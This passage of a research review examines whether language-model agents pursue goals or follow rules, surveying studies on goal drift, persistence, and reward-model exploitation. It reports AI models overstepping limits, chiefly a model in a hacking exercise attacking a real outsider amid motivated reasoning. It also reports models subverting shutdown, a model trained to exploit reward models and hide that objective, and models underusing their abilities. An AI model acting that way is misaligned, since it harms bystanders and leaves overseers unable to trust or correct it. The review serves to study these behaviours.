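Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for this drift. The first was that the agents lost track of the goal because it was too far back in the text. If so, any filler of the same length should have caused similar drift, but most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one repeated word fragment. The second was that the agents tended to continue whatever pattern they found in the context, as the rule predicts. They seemed to do so, since drift increased with the number of the agent's own earlier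 responses that the researchers replaced with meaningless sentences. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations across models were not statistically significant. The third was that some agents are better at reminding themselves of the goal and reasoning about it. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and Claude's investments drifted when it continued one of GPT-4o mini's. But most of these differences were not statistically significant either, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

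*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models hardly drifted. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, they usually continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

Some apparent drift may have come from agents understanding the task differently. GPT-5-mini drifted after a handover until it was told explicitly in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Most agents recovered well after a similar handover in a hospital simulation, where they sorted a queue of patients. An observer who knew only the assigned goal could not have predicted this difference.

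The researchers also changed the goal directly. After each model had maximised profits for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the original prompt to say that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, but the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

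For the models that switched, the goal description is clearly better, since the history contained 15 quarters of examples of the wrong behaviour. The models that did not switch may have been copying their earlier kind of purchase, or they may have adopted profit as a goal and kept it when the prompt changed. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making the kind of stock they had been buying unprofitable when the prompt changes. An agent still pursuing profit should then buy something else, while one copying its earlier purchases should keep buying the same kind of stock.

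### Persisting with a goal that is no longer best

People also persist with goals longer than they should, so persistence alone doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a game that an earlier study had designed to measure this tendency. The player tries to fill as many fishing nets as possible, each with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). Every turn offers a different number of each. Choosing a different animal empties the net, but the offers change over time, sometimes suddenly, and switching is often the better choice.

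For each turn, the researchers calculated how much the player would gain by abandoning the current animal. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is zero for an ideal player, positive for one that stays too long, and negative for one that switches too readily.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
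|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Centaur is a model that other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to imitate people. The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so Molinaro and colleagues could not calculate an indifference point for it.

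The goal "fill as many nets as possible" predicts an indifference point of zero for every competent player, but none of them had an indifference point of zero. The rule "choose the same animal as last time" predicts almost all of Claude's choices, much better than the goal does. The order of the animals changed randomly on every turn, so Claude wasn't simply choosing the first one listed.

When Gemini and GPT-5 switched animals, they nearly always chose the best alternative, which the goal predicts and the same rule does not. A good description of these two models therefore needs both the goal and a bias towards staying, much as it does for people. Gemini may resemble people simply because the data from the original study were public and could have been in its training text.

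### A moved goal and a useless key

In a gridworld, experimenters can move the target without changing the wording of the task. GPT-OSS-20B performed about equally well when researchers rotated or reflected its maps or swapped the start and the goal. This is evidence against rules tied to a fixed direction, but it is consistent with the rule "step towards the goal square", because the direction of that step changes with the map.

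*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that all of the model's moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were in the densest mazes. A model that simply stepped towards the goal would do worse in mazes, because the direct way often leads into a wall, and so would a model that looked for a route but was not very good at finding one.

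Levels with a locked door are more informative. The model had to fetch a key before it could pass the door, and it succeeded in every run. The rule "step towards the goal square" predicts that the model would get stuck at the door. Saying that the model has the goal of reaching the square predicts success, and so does a rule that lists the key, the door and the goal square in order.

With the door removed, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, but few of its moves were mistakes. About 97% of its moves were optimal and 75% of the rest went towards the key, so mistakes in that direction made up about 2% of all moves. In other levels, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up this key in 67% of runs. The goal of reaching the square gives no reason to prefer either route, so explaining this preference also requires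 some attraction to keys. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text.

The researchers also looked for a map inside the network by training probes to read what was on each square from its internal activity. The better kind of probe was right about 70% of the time or slightly more. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this imprecise map and compared them with the moves the model made.

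If the blurred map shows what the model believes, it should predict the model's moves better than the true map does. Overall it did slightly worse, matching 82.5% of moves compared with 86.9% for the true map. However, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the blurred one, which suggests that the model sometimes moved sensibly towards a goal whose location it had slightly wrong. Some of these matches would occur by chance, so a fair comparison would need a second map, blurred to the same degree but unrelated to the model's activity.

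The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% just afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network therefore holds some information about a plan, but the evidence is much weaker than that from the map of arrows in the Sokoban agent. The researchers could redirect the model by changing its internal activity only when they changed every layer at once, so they could not show that it uses the particular signals that the probes read.

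When fog hid most of the map until the model came near, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, did the same. An observer who had seen GPT-OSS-20B reach goals on fully visible maps would have predicted this behaviour poorly, although the assigned goal had not changed.

### Separating effort from ability

An agent that fails at its task may be unable to do it, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates these. It compares an agent's performance with the best it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

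goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score with its abilities − random score)

An agent scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully and 0 if it does no better than chance, so a weak agent can score 1 on a task it does badly.

In one of their tasks, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It must measure the blocks first. Each measurement has a random error of about 10%, which the agent can reduce by averaging several measurements. For a 9-centimetre block, the typical error falls from 0.9 centimetres with one measurement to 0.3 with nine. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers give it a separate test in which it only has to estimate a block's height. They then simulate the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task.

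Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17.4, and its towers average 16.6. The model's goal-directedness is then 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67.

Most of the eight models tested did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. "Measure each block once, then build" predicts this behaviour better than "build the best towers you can".

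The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and that order largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. A score from one task therefore helps predict how hard a model will work on another, whereas a separate rule for each task would not. Telling a model that its answer did not matter lowered its performance. Encouragement raised it somewhat, but not to the model's full ability.

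The measure depends on the separate tests showing what a model can do. A model might also make little effort on those tests, and the measure would then underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The measure also does not compare the goal with a rule. A score of 0.67 shows that the assigned goal does not fully describe the behaviour, but it does not identify what is missing from the description.

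Training may give an agent a goal that competes with its assigned task. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements. They measured only how strongly the models pursued goals written in the prompt, and Arike and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study of drift. Changing the task shows whether an agent uses its assigned target. If its behaviour stays the same, the cause could be the history, a familiar sequence of actions, or a goal from training. A goal from training should lead the agent towards the same kind of outcome across many assigned tasks, including in new situations with no history to continue.

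## Language models with unstated objectives: testing rival explanations of one behaviour

When the prompt doesn't state a goal, an observer has to infer one from the model's behaviour and then test that inference on new behaviour. Researchers can make this easier by training a goal into a model themselves, because they then know the intended goal and which cases they left out of the training.

Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 by training a language model to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download.

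### Five flaws left out of training

Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama on computer-written documents describing 52 flaws of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is out of place. This stage gave the model information about the flaws but did not reward it for exploiting them.

In the second stage, preference training, the researchers generated several answers to each question, counted the flaws each answer exploited, and trained the model to favour the answers with the highest counts over those with the lowest. They used 46 flaws for this and held out five, removing every example they could detect in which an answer exploited, or could have exploited, one of the five. In the third stage, they trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

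They then tested five of the trained flaws and all five held-out ones, with 100 questions for each. Preference training had made the model exploit both groups of flaws more often, and the third stage did not reverse this.

The goal "get high scores from reward models" predicts that the model will also exploit the five held-out flaws. If the documents describe reward models as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, a model with this goal should add chocolate even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. A list of 46 separate habits makes no prediction about those five flaws.

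The rule "do what the training documents link to the topic" is a better rival to the goal explanation than a list of habits is. It also predicts the held-out cases, because the documents linked all 52 behaviours to their topics, and it is about as short as the goal. The documents alone evidently had some effect, because the model already exploited the held-out flaws somewhat before preference training.

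The result was different when the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using preference training. The model exploited the trained flaws more often than before, but the held-out ones less often. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples in which an answer could have exploited a held-out flaw and did not. Imitating those examples would teach the model not to exploit such flaws. Preference training uses only the difference between two answers, so it teaches the model nothing about a held-out flaw that neither answer exploits. Whatever the explanation, an observer who knew only that the training answers exploited reward models could not have predicted whether the model would exploit new flaws.

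### New preferences and awkward questions

Another of their tests comes closer to distinguishing the goal from the rule. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. In some versions the preference was a reward model's, and in others it belonged to a different source, such as a mathematician. They then asked the model about an unrelated article and checked whether its answer followed the preference.

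| Situation | "Get high scores from reward models" | "Do what the documents link to the topic" | What Llama did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held-out flaw applies | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploited it more often after preference training |
| An article reveals a new preference | Follows it more often if it is a reward model's | No difference between reward models and others | Showed only a small difference |
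| Someone asks about its objective | Conceals it | Repeats what the documents say | Often revealed it until the third stage |

Llama's preference for following reward models grew only slightly during training, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. In the original model, a version of Anthropic's Haiku, the gap between following reward models and following other sources grew by 11 percentage points. These results are some evidence that Haiku has the goal, but very little evidence that Llama does.

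Llama's answers to questions about its objective are more direct evidence against the goal. One of the 52 flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour. A model seeking high scores should therefore have kept quiet about the flaws without further training. Yet before the third stage, an automated interrogator could easily get Llama to talk about them. In one answer, Llama attributed its odd habits to the flaws and added that reward models give such explanations low scores. Llama might not have expected anyone to score these conversations, but that explanation needs evidence besides the confession.

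Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a common cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and found one feature that was active when the model recommended films, used needless decimal places or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described these flaws. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism, but a feature that represents "material from those documents" would support the rule just as well. In the original Llama, the feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not report altering the feature's activity to test whether it causes the behaviours.

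A version of outcome devaluation could help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could tell the model that engineers have corrected the reward model, which now gives lower scores to recipes with chocolate. If the model's goal is to score well with the reward model, it should stop adding chocolate, but if it only has a habit of adding what the documents mentioned, it should continue.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

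Researchers rarely know in advance what goal a model might have. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in one run it tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

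The model had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests that it may have meant to stay within the exercise and mistaken real people for part of it. It may instead have been willing to use any route to the flag that nobody had clearly forbidden, or it may just have carried on with the plan in its notes. All three explanations fit the original run.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation with no internet access. In long tasks, a written summary periodically replaces the full record of what a model has done. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary made just before an important step in the attack, after adding up to 16 clarifications. Most of these stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. One was that this line of attack would not reach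 the flag. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from none to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in every replay. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays.

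| Addition to the summary | "Stay within the exercise, but takes the target to be part of it" | "Reach the flag by any route not clearly forbidden" | "Carry on with the plan in the summary" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is a real outsider | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continued |
| This route will not reach the flag | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continued |
| Do not attack | Stops | Stops | No definite prediction | Stopped in 22 of 25 replays |

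The innocent explanation fits the results poorly, since better information about the target should have stopped the attack. The second row seems to favour the rule over the goal of reaching the flag, but the model may have overlooked or disbelieved the note about the route, which was one of 16 clarifications in a summary that still listed the attack as a next step. Adding that note alone, and then removing the attack from the list of next steps, would better distinguish the rule from the goal.

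The innocent explanation might still hold if the model acted on a belief different from the one it reported when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues tracked its reported beliefs by questioning it after every turn in the replays with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete its task. But a second model, which reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed, judged the observations to be evidence against a connection to the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, neutral in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

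Many of the model's arguments were also plainly invalid. It sometimes argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment to be artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they describe their evidence for this cause as fairly indirect. If they are right, the beliefs a model reports during a task poorly predict what it will do, because those beliefs partly result from what it is already doing.

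The strong effect of an explicit prohibition recalls a 2025 dispute about models that kept working despite a shutdown notice. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the resistance vanished once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reported that, across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

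### The same behaviour in a hundred scenarios

The replays all continued one run, so they could not show whether the behaviour depended on that run's history. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to its last stage in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figures were 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models.

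One unusual summary therefore does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour. A tendency to pursue the flag through outsiders predicts that behaviour across different exercises, but a rule such as "when the permitted routes fail, try the next one" may predict it equally well.

Two models with the same low attack rate can lead to different predictions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both completed no attacks, but when they held back, GPT-5.5's written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. If this reasoning accurately reflects why each model held back, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often but not Opus 5.5, which an experimenter could test.

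Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. "Avoids harming outsiders" and "avoids harming outsiders when it suspects a test" predict the same behaviour in every run where the model suspects a test.

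### Consistent and inconsistent error

Mythos 5 behaved differently from one run of the original exercise to the next, and some researchers regard such variation as evidence against a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a way to measure it. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers scatter around the correct one.

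For programming tasks, they score each automatic check of the model's code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes a given check in a proportion p of its attempts, then:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

For a single check, dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p, the pass rate. A model whose pass rate rises from 20% to 80% therefore becomes four times as "incoherent", even though it fails far less often. This result does not apply to multiple-choice questions, for which Hägele and colleagues use a related formula based on the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

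The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because among attempts at the same science question or programming task, the longer half was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although the two halves had similar success rates. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

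Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster with size. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

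Averaging several answers reduces the variance without changing the bias. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and error-incoherence to about 0.43. An agent acting in the world usually cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo the first one and try again.

### Why consistency is not the same as a goal

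These results help predict how reliable a model will be, but they are weaker evidence about goals than the interpretation suggests, because an agent that only follows a rule can also be perfectly consistent. The invented agent that always steps east has no target, yet it would make the same mistake every time on a mirrored map, so its error-incoherence would be 0.

An agent can also pursue a target in only some of its runs. If we score each of Mythos 5's 43 original runs as 1 when it stayed within the exercise and 0 when it took an unsanctioned action, it scored 1 in 34 of them. Its error-incoherence, the share of its error that counts as inconsistency, is therefore 34/43, or 0.79. The 25 replays with all 16 clarifications began with an attack already under way, and the model never stopped, so its error-incoherence there is 0. The different starting point probably accounts for much of the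 difference. The model may vary a good deal from run to run in whether it starts such a plan, even if it continues very steadily once it has started.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Their tasks have clear correct answers, and they believe that training rewarded roughly what its designers intended. When the reward is badly chosen, they expect the error it causes to remain as models improve, while other kinds of error shrink. CoinRun raises another problem, since the agent learned a proxy even though its reward was correct.

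The measure also compares repeated attempts at the same question, whereas a goal description has to predict behaviour across different questions. A model could consistently give one wrong answer to each of a hundred questions without the hundred mistakes having anything in common. To look for a goal, researchers could infer what the wrong answers to half of the questions have in common, then check whether this predicts the wrong answers to the other half better than a rule chosen from the same first half.
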